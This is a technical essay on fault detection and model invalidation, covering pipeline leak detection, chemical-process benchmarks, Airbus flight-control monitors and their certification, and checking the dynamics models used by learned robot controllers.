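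Failures to detect large releases are harder to excuse, and software or SCADA data gave the first sign of only 11 of those 28. The largest, 843,444 gallons of crude oil, came from an Enbridge pipeline in Michigan in July 2010. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the leak had continued for more than 17 hours. Control-room staff had received alarms but attributed them to column separation, in which a pocket of vapour forms in the line and upsets the volume balance. They restarted the pumps twice. The alarms were correct, but column separation gave the staff a plausible reason to believe that the pipe was sound and the balance calculation was wrong. Shaw and colleagues suspect that procedures allowed controllers to ignore alarms or restart pumps during several of the large releases.

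The incident database covers only actual releases, so it provides no false-alarm rate, and a system whose alarm was always on would be counted as detecting every release.

### The industry's objections

The American Petroleum Institute and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines objected in joint comments that the draft mixed trivial spills with serious ones (API/AOPL, 2012). They also said it failed to stress that software and SCADA data had identified 39% of the larger releases, compared with 12% of all releases. They added that the response rate on leak detection looked poor because operators do not have to answer those questions for the smallest spills.

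PHMSA's *Summary of Comments to Leak Detection Draft Report and Contractor Responses* includes the contractor's replies that readers could already find the 39%, and that the small spills had a negligible effect on the study's summary. The second reply is roughly right for the unanswered forms, since leaving out the 32 releases with no recorded identifier raises the share for software and SCADA data from 12% to only 14%.

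The associations had a stronger case on meters. The draft stated that flow meters reliably accurate to better than about 1% were difficult to find. The associations replied that even a bad meter is accurate to 0.5%, and that the meters companies use for billing are usually better than 0.25%. The final version keeps the 1% figure but applies it to the cumulative uncertainty of the whole metering system. With billing-quality meters at both ends and independent errors, the detection limit could fall to about 0.35% in steady flow. A leak of 350 barrels a day on the example pipeline would still go undetected.

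API/AOPL also pointed out that the study drew on interviews with only nine of 350 liquid-pipeline operators and did not establish why the software so often failed to identify a release first. Both criticisms are fair. The counts show how often people noticed a leak before the software did, but not whether the cause was a wide threshold, a bad meter or an alarm that someone dismissed. The associations asked for a warning that staff come to assume alarms are false when a system is oversensitive, and the final study includes one.

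### Leaks since 2012

A recent pipeline leak in Pennsylvania was probably far too small for a mass balance to detect. Residents of Upper Makefield Township complained of odours in September 2023, but the pipeline company, Sunoco, found no leak at the time. Insurance Journal (2025) reports PHMSA's preliminary finding that jet fuel leaked from the line for at least 16 months and contaminated household wells. PHMSA criticised Sunoco's "apparent inability to effectively detect the leak", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

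Senator Steve Santarsiero's *Timeline of Upper Makefield Sunoco Pipeline Leak* (2026) puts the reported loss at 156 barrels. Spread over 16 months, that is about 13 gallons a day. A balance using meters accurate to 1% could detect such a leak only on a line carrying no more than about 30 barrels a day. Residents detected the leak by smell, but the company did not connect their complaints to the pipeline until January 2025.

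*Michigan Spill Prompts Federal Probe of Energy Transfer Pipelines' Safety* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that in October 2026 another spill from a pipeline of Energy Transfer, Sunoco's parent company, led to a federal investigation. Single cases like these cannot show whether the detection rate has changed since 2012. Some pipelines still have no continuous monitoring. PRCI, the pipeline industry's research council, has funded guidance on installing leak-detection software because a "significant number of pipelines" lack it.

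### The Tennessee Eastman process

Chemical engineers often test monitoring methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that James Downs and Ernest Vogel of Eastman Chemical published in 1993. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* still used it in 2025. The plant uses a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper to turn gases into two liquid products. It is unstable without a controller, so the test data come from a plant under feedback control.

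*SensorSCAN* (2022) lists 52 variables: 22 continuous measurements, 19 periodic chemical analyses and 11 controller commands. There are 20 standard faults, and some versions add a 21st. Faults 1 to 7 are sudden steps, such as the loss of a feed, and 8 to 12 make a variable more erratic. Fault 13 is a slow drift in the reaction rates, 14 and 15 are sticking valves, and the causes of 16 to 20 are undisclosed.

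The traditional monitor for this plant uses principal component analysis to compute two numbers, T² and Q. T² measures how far the plant has moved along the directions in which healthy data vary most, relative to its usual variation along them. Q is the squared distance from the plane those directions define, so it is the squared size of a set of parity residuals estimated from data.

Suppose two thermometers measure the temperature in one box, which usually varies around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and each thermometer has noise of 0.1. If both read 13, Q is zero and T² is about 9, because the readings match but the box is unusually hot. If they read 10.5 and 9.5, T² is zero but Q is 50 times its average value, because the readings differ.

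In *Explainability* (2021), principal component analysis detected on average 62% of faulty samples with the T² statistic and 75% with the Q statistic. A deep neural network reached 96% accuracy, which is not directly comparable with those detection rates because accuracy also includes correct decisions on healthy data.

These results leave out faults 3, 9 and 15, as many papers do. The usual statistics flag these faults in only a few per cent of samples, hardly more often than they raise false alarms. If the 75% covers the other 17 faults, adding those three at 2% each would lower it to about 64%.

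Fault 3 is a step in the temperature of one feed, fault 9 makes the same temperature erratic, and fault 15 is a sticking valve on the condenser's cooling water. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021), citing earlier studies, says these faults go undetected because they cause no observable change in the mean, variance or higher-order statistics of the data. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) notes that adding past readings to principal component analysis did not help much with these three. All three have only a small effect on the measurements. The 2020 paper calls them incipient faults, although none of them grows slowly.

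*Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes "controllable" faults, for which feedback control compensates so well that the process state hardly changes. An operator may not mind missing such a fault during normal production, but missing it matters more for a safety guarantee, because a valve that sticks harmlessly today may have to move quickly in an emergency.

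### DAMADICS and the sugar factory

The Tennessee Eastman data come entirely from a simulation. DAMADICS, a European research network, built its benchmark around three working actuators at a sugar factory in Lublin, Poland. Two controlled juice flow into and out of the evaporators, and the third controlled the water supply to a boiler. Each had a valve, a pneumatic motor to move it, and a positioner that adjusted the air pressure until the valve reached the commanded position.

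Bartyś, Patton and colleagues published the benchmark in 2006. It defines 19 faults, including a clogged valve, an eroded valve seat, a perforated diaphragm and a faulty flow sensor. In autumn 2001, staff introduced a few kinds of fault into the running factory, for example by partly opening a bypass around a valve. Researchers have to study most of the others in simulation, because operators don't want to damage equipment in a working factory.

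Isolating a fault is difficult even in a component as simple as a valve. In the basic model, the flow equals a position-dependent coefficient times the square root of the pressure difference across the valve. A partly open bypass, an eroded seat and a flow sensor with too high a gain all raise the measured flow, and at one valve position they can raise it by the same percentage at every pressure. Data from several positions can separate some of these faults, because the bypass adds the same flow at every position while the sensor error grows with the flow. Seat erosion changes the dynamics, and its effect depends on how the coefficient has changed at each position, which the engineer does not know in advance.

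### Why plants turned to statistics

Writing equations for one valve is manageable, but a whole plant has hundreds of valves, along with reactions and heat losses that engineers know only roughly. Somebody also has to keep the equations up to date, and most companies in the pipeline interviews had at most one engineer dedicated to leak detection. Statistical process monitoring needs only recordings of normal operation, which plants already store.

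Plants also change products, feedstocks and production rates, and each change can invalidate a model that engineers linearised around the old operating point. A statistical model becomes outdated too, but engineers can refit it to a new recording without deriving new equations. Until they do, setting the two-thermometer box to 13 raises T² above its 1% threshold of 6.6, even though a good physical model would have predicted the change.

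Alarm floods were another reason. Industry guidance defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms. Floods occur because plants traditionally set separate limits on each variable, and one fault can push dozens of connected variables past their limits.

Setting a separate limit for each variable also increases false alarms. If each of 52 independent variables has a 1% chance of crossing its limit at any given reading on a healthy plant, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A single T² or Q test can keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, and a fault that disturbs many variables produces only one or two alarms.

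But those alarms contain almost no information about the cause. The usual remedy is a contribution plot, which shows how much each variable adds to T² or Q. If one of the two thermometers reads 1 degree too high, so that the readings are 11 and 10, the statistical model estimates 10.5 for both, and each sensor contributes half of Q. With three thermometers, the faulty one contributes two-thirds of Q, and the two healthy ones share the rest.

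Feedback control makes plots of each variable's deviation from normal more misleading. In Tennessee Eastman fault 4, the cooling water entering the reactor suddenly becomes warmer. The controller increases the flow of water, and the reactor soon returns to its normal temperature. The command to the cooling valve then stays further from its usual value than any other variable, even though the valve is working correctly. A residual based on the reactor's heat balance would not identify the cause either, but it would depend on a short list of assumptions that engineers could check, including one about the cooling water's temperature.

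A classifier can learn to name faults from labelled examples, and the simulator can supply as many as researchers want. A real plant has few recordings of past faults and none of faults that have not yet occurred. *SensorSCAN* therefore groups similar data without labels, but an engineer still has to work out what each group means.

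## Why few methods reached service, and which did

Aircraft manufacturers, unlike most process plants, have detailed equations for their product and engineers to keep those equations up to date. Even so, few of the methods that researchers developed for aircraft have reached passenger service.

Ali Zolghadri, a control engineer at the University of Bordeaux, wrote in *Advanced model-based FDIR techniques for aerospace systems* (2012) that the aerospace industry had not really accepted the methods coming out of universities. (FDIR stands for fault detection, identification and recovery.) Researchers had published about 4,000 papers on fault detection and diagnosis in the previous decade, across all branches of engineering. In *The Challenge of Advanced Model-Based FDIR Techniques for Aerospace Systems* (2013), Zolghadri called the use of modern methods on flying systems "extremely limited"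 and gave the Airbus A380 as an exception. In *A review of fault management issues in aircraft systems* (2024), Zolghadri still saw a "noticeable disparity" between academic methods and the industry's needs.

This is an insider's judgement based mainly on European projects, not a count of the monitors in service. It also depends on the strict definition in *Model-Based Fault Management for Aerospace Systems* (Zolghadri, 2019), which counts a method as applied only once it is in commercial or mission use, so a successful flight test does not qualify.

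Methods have reached service somewhat more often for the sensors that measure airspeed, pressure and angle of attack. Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, two of whom work at Airbus, write in *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (2024) that manufacturers have been adding computed checks to these sensors for more than two decades. Airbus's computed back-up airspeed meets even Zolghadri's definition.

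### Technology readiness levels

Engineers describe how far a method has come with technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA developed. For a fault monitor, the levels mean roughly this:

| Level | Stage | Who usually does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Theory, simulation and proof of concept | Universities |
| 4–5 | Tests in realistic conditions, such as on an actuator bench | Often nobody |
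| 6–8 | Prototype, flight tests and certification | Manufacturers |
| 9 | Routine service | Manufacturers |

Zolghadri (2017), in *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems*, calls levels 4 and 5 the "death valley" and gives several reasons why methods stop there.

### The existing checks already worked

One reason is that manufacturers already had monitors that did the job. A runaway is a fault in which a control surface, such as an elevator, moves without a command and may keep going until it hits its stop. An Airbus flight control computer has a command channel that drives the actuator and a separate monitoring channel. To detect runaways, the monitoring channel computes:

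r = i − K (u − y)

Here *i* is the current measured at the actuator's valve, *u* is the position command the monitoring channel computes, *y* is the surface's position from a separate sensor, and K is the gain of the position loop. If *r* stays above a threshold for a set confirmation time, the system disables the actuator's control or the faulty computer.

If the command channel's own position sensor starts to read 2 degrees too low, the channel sends 2K too much current, and *r* jumps to 2K before the surface has moved far. Zolghadri reports that simple checks of this kind cover enough runaways and give no false alarms. A manufacturer has little reason to replace such a check unless a new one is clearly better.

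The check is itself a residual, but its model is a single gain. It tests whether the current follows the control law, not whether the actuator responds to the current. If the surface jams at 3 degrees under a command of 5, both channels calculate a current of 2K and *r* stays at zero. Airbus has a separate monitor for jams.

Many early papers argued that models should replace duplicate sensors, which are heavy and expensive. Zolghadri considers that argument misleading for aerospace, where models are more useful as a supplement to duplicate sensors. The case for keeping existing methods is weaker for air data sensors than for actuators. Lopes and colleagues list icing, lightning, a damaged nose cone and forgotten probe covers as causes that can make several sensors wrong at once, so that a vote among them fails, as happened on flight 888T.

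Designers wanted better actuator monitors so that they could make the aircraft's structure lighter and save fuel. The structure has to withstand the loads that a fault creates before the monitor stops it, and those loads are smaller if the monitor catches the fault before the control surface has moved as far.

### Rare conditions matter more than the average

A monitor with excellent average results can still be unusable. Suppose a monitor gives no false alarms in 99.9% of flying time, but gives one every ten hours in the 0.1% spent in severe turbulence. That averages one false alarm per 10,000 hours. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would have one every two days. A 1,000-hour test under the same mix of conditions would have a 90% chance of producing no false alarms.

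Zolghadri writes that many academic designs perform poorly in these unusual situations. Lopes and colleagues' review of more than 40 papers supports this for air data sensors. Some designs assume that wind is constant or changes slowly, and most of the methods that learn from data had used only simulated data. In real flight, the aerodynamic coefficients and the engines' behaviour differ noticeably from the models. Lopes and colleagues want researchers to report when false alarms occur as well as how often, because a false alarm is most harmful during take-off, landing or strong gusts.

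Very calm flight also causes trouble. An aircraft may cruise for hours with hardly any movement of its control surfaces. A monitor that estimates coefficients usually gives old readings less and less weight. With a typical forgetting factor of 0.99, a reading's weight falls to 0.004% after 1,000 further samples. If nothing has moved during those samples, the estimator has discarded its old information and gained none, and a little noise can then make the estimated coefficients very inaccurate. Engineers call this wind-up and have to add safeguards against it.

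### What Airbus requires

Goupil and colleagues list what a monitor must achieve before Airbus will put it in a flight control computer. Undetected faults must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and false alarms must be rare enough not to make the aircraft less reliable. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours, showing by random testing alone that a monitor meets the undetected-fault requirement, at 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 simulated faults without a miss. The ADDSAFE project tested each design on 1,000 simulated faults.

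The flight control computer has little spare capacity, so Airbus prohibits online optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for the best answer at every step. This excludes many published designs. Engineers also have to build the monitor from a limited set of graphical blocks, such as adders, filters and lookup tables, which a tool then converts into code. They therefore have to break matrix calculations into single operations. For example, multiplying a 5-by-4 matrix by a vector takes 20 multiplications and 15 additions.

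Airbus also wants methods with few tuning parameters, which staff who are not experts in the method can set. A Kalman filter with four states can have ten independent numbers in its process-noise matrix alone, and engineers often have no clear way to choose them. Each extra parameter adds to the testing, and engineers may have to tune the monitor again for another control surface or aircraft. Zolghadri argues that a crude method that engineers know how to tune may work better than a complex one that they don't know how to tune.

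Finally, the monitor has to recover quickly after a pilot resets the computer in flight, which is a normal procedure. An observer that needs a minute to converge would be unreliable during that time.

### Certification and its cost

Flight control software must meet the strictest assurance level in aviation, which requires, among other things, that someone other than the code's author verify it. Marcos (2013) summarises the industry's position as "No certification, no flight" in *Report on EU/IEEE-CSS Workshop*, an account of a 2012 meeting at Airbus on fault detection in aerospace.

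According to Zolghadri, certification is hardest for a method that differs in structure from those already in service. Certification also requires deterministic behaviour, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. An adaptive filter can meet this definition because it is a computer program, but its response to a fault depends on what the aircraft has done since the filter started, so engineers have many more situations to test.

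Testing is expensive. Marcos reports that one validation campaign at Airbus could involve up to 20 engineers, so the ADDSAFE partners planned only two campaigns. They ran four, and Airbus paid for the last one itself. The designs reached as high as level 6, and Airbus found the results very promising but still considered the methods quite complex. The slow uptake is therefore not explained by a lack of interest.

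### Where university research stops

Universities reward publications, and Zolghadri points out that work at levels 4 and 5 yields few. The work is slow and risky, and the industrial partner may want to keep the results secret.

Some evidence suggests that academic and industrial engineers have less contact than they used to. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report in *Industry Engagement with Control Research* that industry's share of attendance at events of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) fell from 19% in 2000–2002 to 14% in 2012–2014. Companies remained interested in the technology, though. Between 1998 and 2017, the number of patents that mentioned control systems grew 7.6-fold, while the number of patents of all kinds grew 3.2-fold.

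Academic incentives may explain why a university group stops at level 3, but not why a manufacturer would decline to finish a method that could save it money. The adequacy of the existing checks and the cost of validation better explain the manufacturer's decision.

### Four actuator monitors

Airbus and the University of Bordeaux worked together on several monitors for control surfaces. The next table separates the monitors in service from those that had only been tested when their developers described them.

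| Monitor | What is new | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| A380, oscillatory failures | A simple actuator model | Certified and in service |
| A350, oscillatory failures | Model coefficients estimated in flight | Certified and in service |
| Jammed surfaces | A Kalman filter before the threshold | 70 hours of flight tests, 2014 |
| Runaways | A new fault indicator and decision test | Level 5, on a test bench, 2017 |

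### Oscillatory failures on the A380 and A350

In an oscillatory failure, a faulty signal makes a control surface swing back and forth, which puts extra load on the structure. The A380 monitor compares the actuator's measured position with the position a simple model predicts, then applies a decision rule to the residual.

A real actuator's coefficients vary in operation, so a model with fixed coefficients leaves a residual even when there is no fault. For the A350, the engineers kept the model and the decision rule but added a variant of the extended Kalman filter that estimates the coefficients along with the actuator's position. This variant reduces computation by replacing derivatives with differences between function values. Estimating the coefficients shrank the fault-free residual, and Goupil and colleagues report that the smallest detectable oscillation halved, with false alarms still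 within the requirement.

Like other adaptive models, this filter could learn a fault as normal behaviour, but an oscillation is easier to separate from the coefficients because it continually reverses direction, while they should change slowly. Engineers still have to tune the filter so that it does not follow the oscillation. Goupil and colleagues call this an important problem, which a systematic tuning procedure solved. The engineers also checked offline that the faults remained detectable with the filter. However, because the filter keeps correcting the coefficients, the residual becomes a poor test of them.

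Zolghadri's 2019 slides give a timeline for an A350 monitor, evidently this one, which took about eight years to go from first ideas to service. European regulators certified the aircraft on 30 September 2014 and US regulators on 12 November, and it made its first commercial flight, from Doha to Frankfurt, on 15 January 2015.

### The jamming monitor

A jammed control surface stays in place regardless of the command. Airbus's existing monitor checks the difference between redundant signals against a threshold. The new version first passes that difference through a small Kalman filter, then uses the same decision step. The filter has only two tuning parameters, which the engineers set beforehand so that its output matches a target response.

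Filtering made it possible to halve the threshold, so the monitor can detect a surface stuck at a smaller angle. Tests on 15 A380 flights, 70 hours in total, covered only robustness, because Airbus does not insert faults during real flights for safety reasons. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms in that time, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one every 23 hours, at 95% confidence. Airbus therefore also relied on recorded data and simulations.

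### The runaway monitor

The fourth monitor in the table replaces the residual with an estimated coefficient. It continuously fits a simple model of how the surface follows its command:

y⁺ = a y + b u

The actual model also includes a short delay. In normal operation, *b* is well away from zero. During a runaway, the surface moves regardless of the command, so the command no longer helps predict the position. The estimate of *a* then tends to 1 and the estimate of *b* to 0.

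A stuck surface is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose the healthy values are *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, and the surface sticks at 5 degrees. While the command stays at 5, the healthy values still fit, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. Once the command changes to 8 and then to 2, only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 fit all the data. The monitor therefore needs commands that vary, and it can pause its updates when the command is constant.

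The monitor checks whether *b* has really changed by comparing confidence intervals for its normal value and its current estimate, and it raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. Zolghadri took a starting threshold from a chi-square table and refined it by adding artificial runaways to recorded flight data.

Airbus ran the monitor on a bench with a real actuator and simulated aerodynamic forces. It gave no false alarms in the ground, cruise and approach tests, and it detected every runaway. The table compares its detection times with those of the existing monitor.

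| Simulated fault | Ground, fast runaway | Ground, slow runaway | Cruise, fast runaway | Cruise, slow runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias added to a position reading | Faster | Faster | Faster | Faster |
| Fixed value replaces the position reading | Faster | Faster | Faster | Faster |
| Bias added to the valve current | Same | Same | Faster | Faster |
| Fixed value replaces the valve current | Slower | Faster | Same | Same |

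The new monitor was faster in 11 of 16 cases and slower in one. Zolghadri does not give the size of the differences, so the table does not show how much weight the monitor could save. Computing time was no obstacle, since the monitor used about 0.1% of the processor's capacity, although that was 4.5 times as much as the existing monitor used.

This monitor tests the dynamics more directly than the valve current check does, because *b* describes how the surface responds to a command. But faults in the position reading and in the current both drive *b* towards zero, so its value does not identify the cause. The tests also covered only complete runaways. A partial loss of response that lowered *b* from 0.1 to 0.07 might not cause an alarm.

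*Turning theory to practice in model-based FDI* presents the method as a way to support existing practice rather than replace it. Even so, the method departs further from that practice than the other three monitors do, and it had not passed level 5 by 2017. The two certified monitors changed existing practice less. That fits Zolghadri's point about certification, though four examples are too few to establish it.

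### How engineers rate fault detection

Outside aerospace, the main evidence on adoption is a 2018 opinion survey in which IFAC's industry committee asked its members to rate the impact of 16 control technologies. Some of the results, published in IFAC (2019), appear below.

| Technology | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact expected in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control, the standard simple controller | 91% | 0% | 78% |
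| Model-predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Fault detection and identification | 48% | 17% | 78% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

Fault detection ranked sixth, well ahead of robust and adaptive control, which supply much of the mathematics for advanced monitors. This suggests that industry has not ignored the field. However, the category could include methods as different as voting and neural networks, so the 48% figure does not show how widely observers or parity relations are used.

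The committee had about 80 members, most of whom worked in industry or had spent most of their careers there. If all of them answered, the margin of error on the 48% would be about 11 percentage points. They had also volunteered for a control engineering organisation, so they may rate the subject more highly than other engineers would. Their forecasts were generally optimistic: they expected higher ratings for every advanced technology except estimation and filtering. Zolghadri's 2024 review gives little sign that the expected rise in fault detection had happened, at least for aircraft.

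### Simple checks under other names

Residual checks look much more common if we count simple ones. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) lists automatic fault detection and diagnosis among the high-impact successes of process control. Lopes and colleagues write that aircraft already use simple signal checks extensively, and that researchers rarely study these checks because they are so well established. Engineers often call these checks health monitoring, consistency checks or built-in tests, so a search for "model-based fault detection" would miss many of them.

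Cars are another example. US rules have required on-board diagnostics in new cars since the 1996 model year, and automotive engineers speak of plausibility or rationality checks. Nyberg and Frisk describe one such check, a comparison of measured and calculated air flow, which is a residual. Pipeline mass balances are also residuals, and some of Boeing's new angle-of-attack monitors are residuals in a looser sense.

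Researchers may also underestimate how much industry uses their subject. IFAC concluded from its survey that control researchers are largely unaware of successes outside their own areas. Samad and colleagues repeat Karl Åström's description of control as a "hidden technology", meaning that people who use a machine seldom notice the algorithms that run it.

The disagreement is partly about which methods to count. Zolghadri's assessment concerns observers, robust filters and online estimation, so none of these examples contradicts it. The simple checks are easier to certify and maintain because their models are small: one gain for the runaway check, a lookup table for the engine, and conservation of mass for the pipeline. For the same reason, most of these checks would not respond to an error in a model of how the machine moves.

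## From faulty components to wrong dynamics models

Model invalidation, which rejects a model that cannot explain the data within its stated bounds, developed largely separately from fault detection. In *Model Invalidation*, Smith and Doyle (1989) posed the problem for models with bounds on both noise and modelling error. They called their fuller account *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992), although they write there that the term is misleading, because experiments can invalidate a model but cannot show that it will explain future data.

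### Refuting a model with stated error bounds

The model consists of the nominal equations, an unknown signal *w* for noise and disturbances, and an unknown perturbation Δ for unmodelled dynamics. The engineer states how large *w* and Δ can be. The test looks for the smallest pair that reproduces the data exactly. If even that pair exceeds the bounds, the model is invalid.

Suppose a safety proof for the heated box tolerates a model error *e* of up to 0.1 per step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.05. The one-step residual is

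r = e + v⁺ − 0.9 v

where *v* and *v⁺* are the sensor errors in the two readings. Noise contributes at most 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095, so the model can explain any residual up to 0.195. A residual of 0.15 uses 77% of the allowance. A residual of 0.3 would need 154% of it, which refutes the model. Smith and Doyle proposed tracking this figure while a controller runs. A slow rise would suggest deterioration, and a sudden jump would suggest a failure.

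The test does not show how much of a residual comes from noise and how much from model error. In the box, noise alone or model error alone could explain a residual of 0.09. Smith and Doyle write that engineers run many experiments to separate the two. The test also allows any noise values that make the model fit the data, even a pattern that follows the input, so a model can pass when the noise it requires is very unlikely.

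The 1992 theory used frequency-domain measurements. Poolla and colleagues treated the discrete-time case in 1994, which is closer to what monitoring a running plant requires.

### Fault detection as model invalidation

*Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2016) turns model invalidation into a fault monitor. Its models switch between several sets of linear equations, such as one for when a pump is on and one for when it is off, and the active set is unknown. At each step, a solver searches for states, noise, coefficients and switching that stay within their bounds and reproduce the recent data. If there are none, the monitor raises an alarm. The search is exact, so it finds any contradiction between the model and the data it covers, whereas interval and zonotopic observers often enclose the possible states loosely.

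Searching the whole record would take longer and longer. Harirchi and Ozay therefore ask how much data is enough. A fault is T-detectable if no record of T readings could come from both the healthy model and the fault model:

Bᵀ(healthy) ∩ Bᵀ(fault) = ∅

Here Bᵀ is the set of all input and output records of length T that a model can produce. If the condition holds, a sliding window of T readings is certain to reveal a lasting fault within T readings of its onset. There are no false alarms while the bounds hold. An unmodelled fault can also cause an alarm, but there is no limit on how long that may take.

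Their example is a simulated building with four rooms, two heated slabs and two pumps, in which the second pump's valve sticks halfway. They calculated T = 8 with all six temperatures measured every five minutes, though their comparison of sensor sets gives T = 6 for the same sensors. In the simulation, the fault began at sample 51 and the alarm came at sample 53.

T depended heavily on the choice of sensors. With only the four room temperatures, T was 2 without noise or uncertainty, but more than 100 with them. Measuring two rooms and the slab fed by the faulty valve reduced T to 7, with one fewer sensor.

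Some faults have no finite T. If the valve closes properly but opens only halfway, the building behaves normally while the second pump is off. Harirchi and Ozay handle this with weak detectability, which guarantees detection only once the pump has run. In their simulation, the fault was present from the start, but the first alarm came at sample 31, when the pump first switched on.

### Violations that cause no alarm

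A residual threshold of 0.195 avoids false alarms in the heated box. As with interval observers, noise can cancel part of an error, so an alarm is certain only if the error exceeds 0.195 + 0.095 = 0.29. An error between 0.1 and 0.29 voids the guarantee but may not trigger an alarm.

Suppose the temperature limit is 12 and the controller never adds more heat than 11.855 − 0.9*y*, a cap that allows for the noise and the tolerated error. The box is at 11, the sensor reads 11.05, and the controller adds 1.91. If the model error is 0.28, the next temperature is 12.09. If the sensor then reads 0.05 too low, it shows 12.04. The residual is 0.185, which is too small to trigger the alarm even though the box has passed its limit.

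More readings help if the error lasts, and the table assumes that it is constant. The third column also assumes that the sensor error is equally likely to take any value within its bounds. The last column gives T for an exact search like Harirchi and Ozay's.

| Model error per step | Guarantee | Chance that one residual causes an alarm | Readings that make an alarm certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Holds | 0% | – |
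| 0.12 | Void | 2% | 12 |
| 0.15 | Void | 14% | 5 |
| 0.20 | Void | 55% | 3 |
| 0.30 | Void | 100% | 2 |

If a constant error is 0.11 or less, no number of readings guarantees an alarm. A longer window doesn't help detect an error that lasts only one step, such as one caused by brief contact with another object. The error tolerated in the steps before and after can account for it, so the limit for a guaranteed alarm stays at 0.29.

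Lowering the threshold to 0.005 would catch every error above 0.1, but with the same sensor noise it would also raise an alarm at 90% of readings on a box whose model was perfect. A better remedy is to widen the controller's margin to cover errors up to 0.29 while the monitor still assumes errors of at most 0.1. Every error that breaks the guarantee then triggers an alarm, but the controller has to stay 0.19 further below the limit. The alarm still comes with the reading that follows the error, when the temperature may already be too high.

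### Where learned controllers resemble older ones

A learned controller gets its policy, the rule for choosing commands, from training instead of a designer's equations. This makes little difference to a residual, which needs only the command and the sensor readings.

The possible changes to the plant are also familiar. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes tests of policies that simulated robots learned by trial and error. In these tests, the actuators delivered 40% to 90% of the commanded effort, the body was 1.2 to 1.6 times as heavy, or friction ranged from a tenth of normal to twice normal. A control engineer would call these actuator and parameter faults, and existing methods for them apply directly.

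The limits of fault detection methods also apply to detecting wrong dynamics models. In *Rapid Mismatch Estimation via Neural Network Informed Variational Inference* (2025), researchers attached unknown masses to a robot arm and estimated them consistently over 60 experiments. When the mass hung close to the axis of the arm's tip, it hardly twisted the tip, so its centre was hard to locate. The data lacked the variety needed to locate it, just as data from the heated box lack variety when its temperature is constant.

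Sensor faults can still look like model errors. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports the residual of a learned model that predicts a robot's next observation. In one kitchen task, moving the camera raised the residual for most of the run, although the physics of the robot and the objects had not changed.

### No list of faults

An invalidation test needs no list of faults, but isolation usually needs one, and nobody can list every way a learned model might be wrong. A list of physical laws can partly replace the list of faults. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) looked for errors in simulators used to train policies. They computed a residual for each of several equations that a correct simulator must satisfy, such as those for fixed link lengths and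 conservation of energy. Together, the residuals resemble a signature table with one residual per law.

The experiments used simulators with 15 injected faults. Without observation noise, the method identified the violated equation every time and raised no false alarms. A second stage fitted one physical parameter at a time and found the right one in all seven cases where a single parameter was wrong. If no parameter explains the data, the method reports that instead of naming the closest match, which banks of fault models usually cannot do. A standard statistical test located the faults almost as well when given the same residuals, so most of the benefit came from having the physical equations.

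The method was also used to compare 350 pairs of simulator releases. It found no change in the dynamics, but found that one robot's observations contained an out-of-date position, which amounts to a sensor fault. All these tests were on simulators with known equations, which a neural network trained on recordings does not come with.

Another approach is to keep a list of dynamics models and let the controller choose among them. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a safety filter, which changes a controller's command as little as possible to keep the plant within its limits. The filter scores every model by its prediction error over the last few steps. It then requires the command to be safe under the best model, or under every model whose score is within a set tolerance of the best.

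In the simulation, a small quadrotor flew between obstacles with an unknown payload and a wind that reversed without warning. The bank held 11,341 models, and the scores covered the last 0.1 seconds.

| Safety filter | Runs that were safe and reached the goal, out of 26 starts |
|---|---|
| True parameters supplied | 100% |
| Bank of models | 100% |
| Three adaptive filters | 88%, 62% and 62% |
| Worst-case filter | 0% |
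| Fixed model | 0% |

Even with 26 successes in 26 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also favours the bank because its models included the payload's effect on the controls, while the adaptive filters modelled only an extra force. In tests of a real quadrotor flying past an obstacle in a fan's wind, the vehicle stayed within its limit in all eight flights with the bank but exceeded it in six of eight with the fixed model.

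The guarantee holds only if the bank contains a model under which the system is no safer than under the true dynamics, and the tolerance is wide enough to keep that model. AL-Sunni and colleagues chose the tolerance by experiment. As in the F-16 filter banks, the method favors the best model even if that model predicts badly. In the real flights, the bank represented both wind and a swinging payload as a sideways force. That was good enough to avoid the obstacle, but an operator could not have used it to tell which of the two was present.

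### A model fitted to data

Little of the existing theory covers learned models. The survey by Sheikhi and colleagues lists 34 works on linear plants with a perfect model and eight on nonlinear plants known only through data.

There are some reasons to trust a model derived from physics outside the recorded conditions, but trusting a fitted model there requires an added assumption. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) assumes a limit on how fast the plant's response can change as its state changes. The method uses this limit to bound the response between and beyond the recorded points, then tests new data against the bounds.

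Suppose engineers know only that the heated box, with no heat going in, goes from 10 to 9 degrees in one step, and that changing the starting temperature by one degree changes the next temperature by at most one degree. From 12, the next temperature could be anywhere from 7 to 11. The true value is 10.8, but a badly faulty box that went to 8 would also pass the test. The test is weakest away from the recorded data, where a fitted model is most likely to be wrong.

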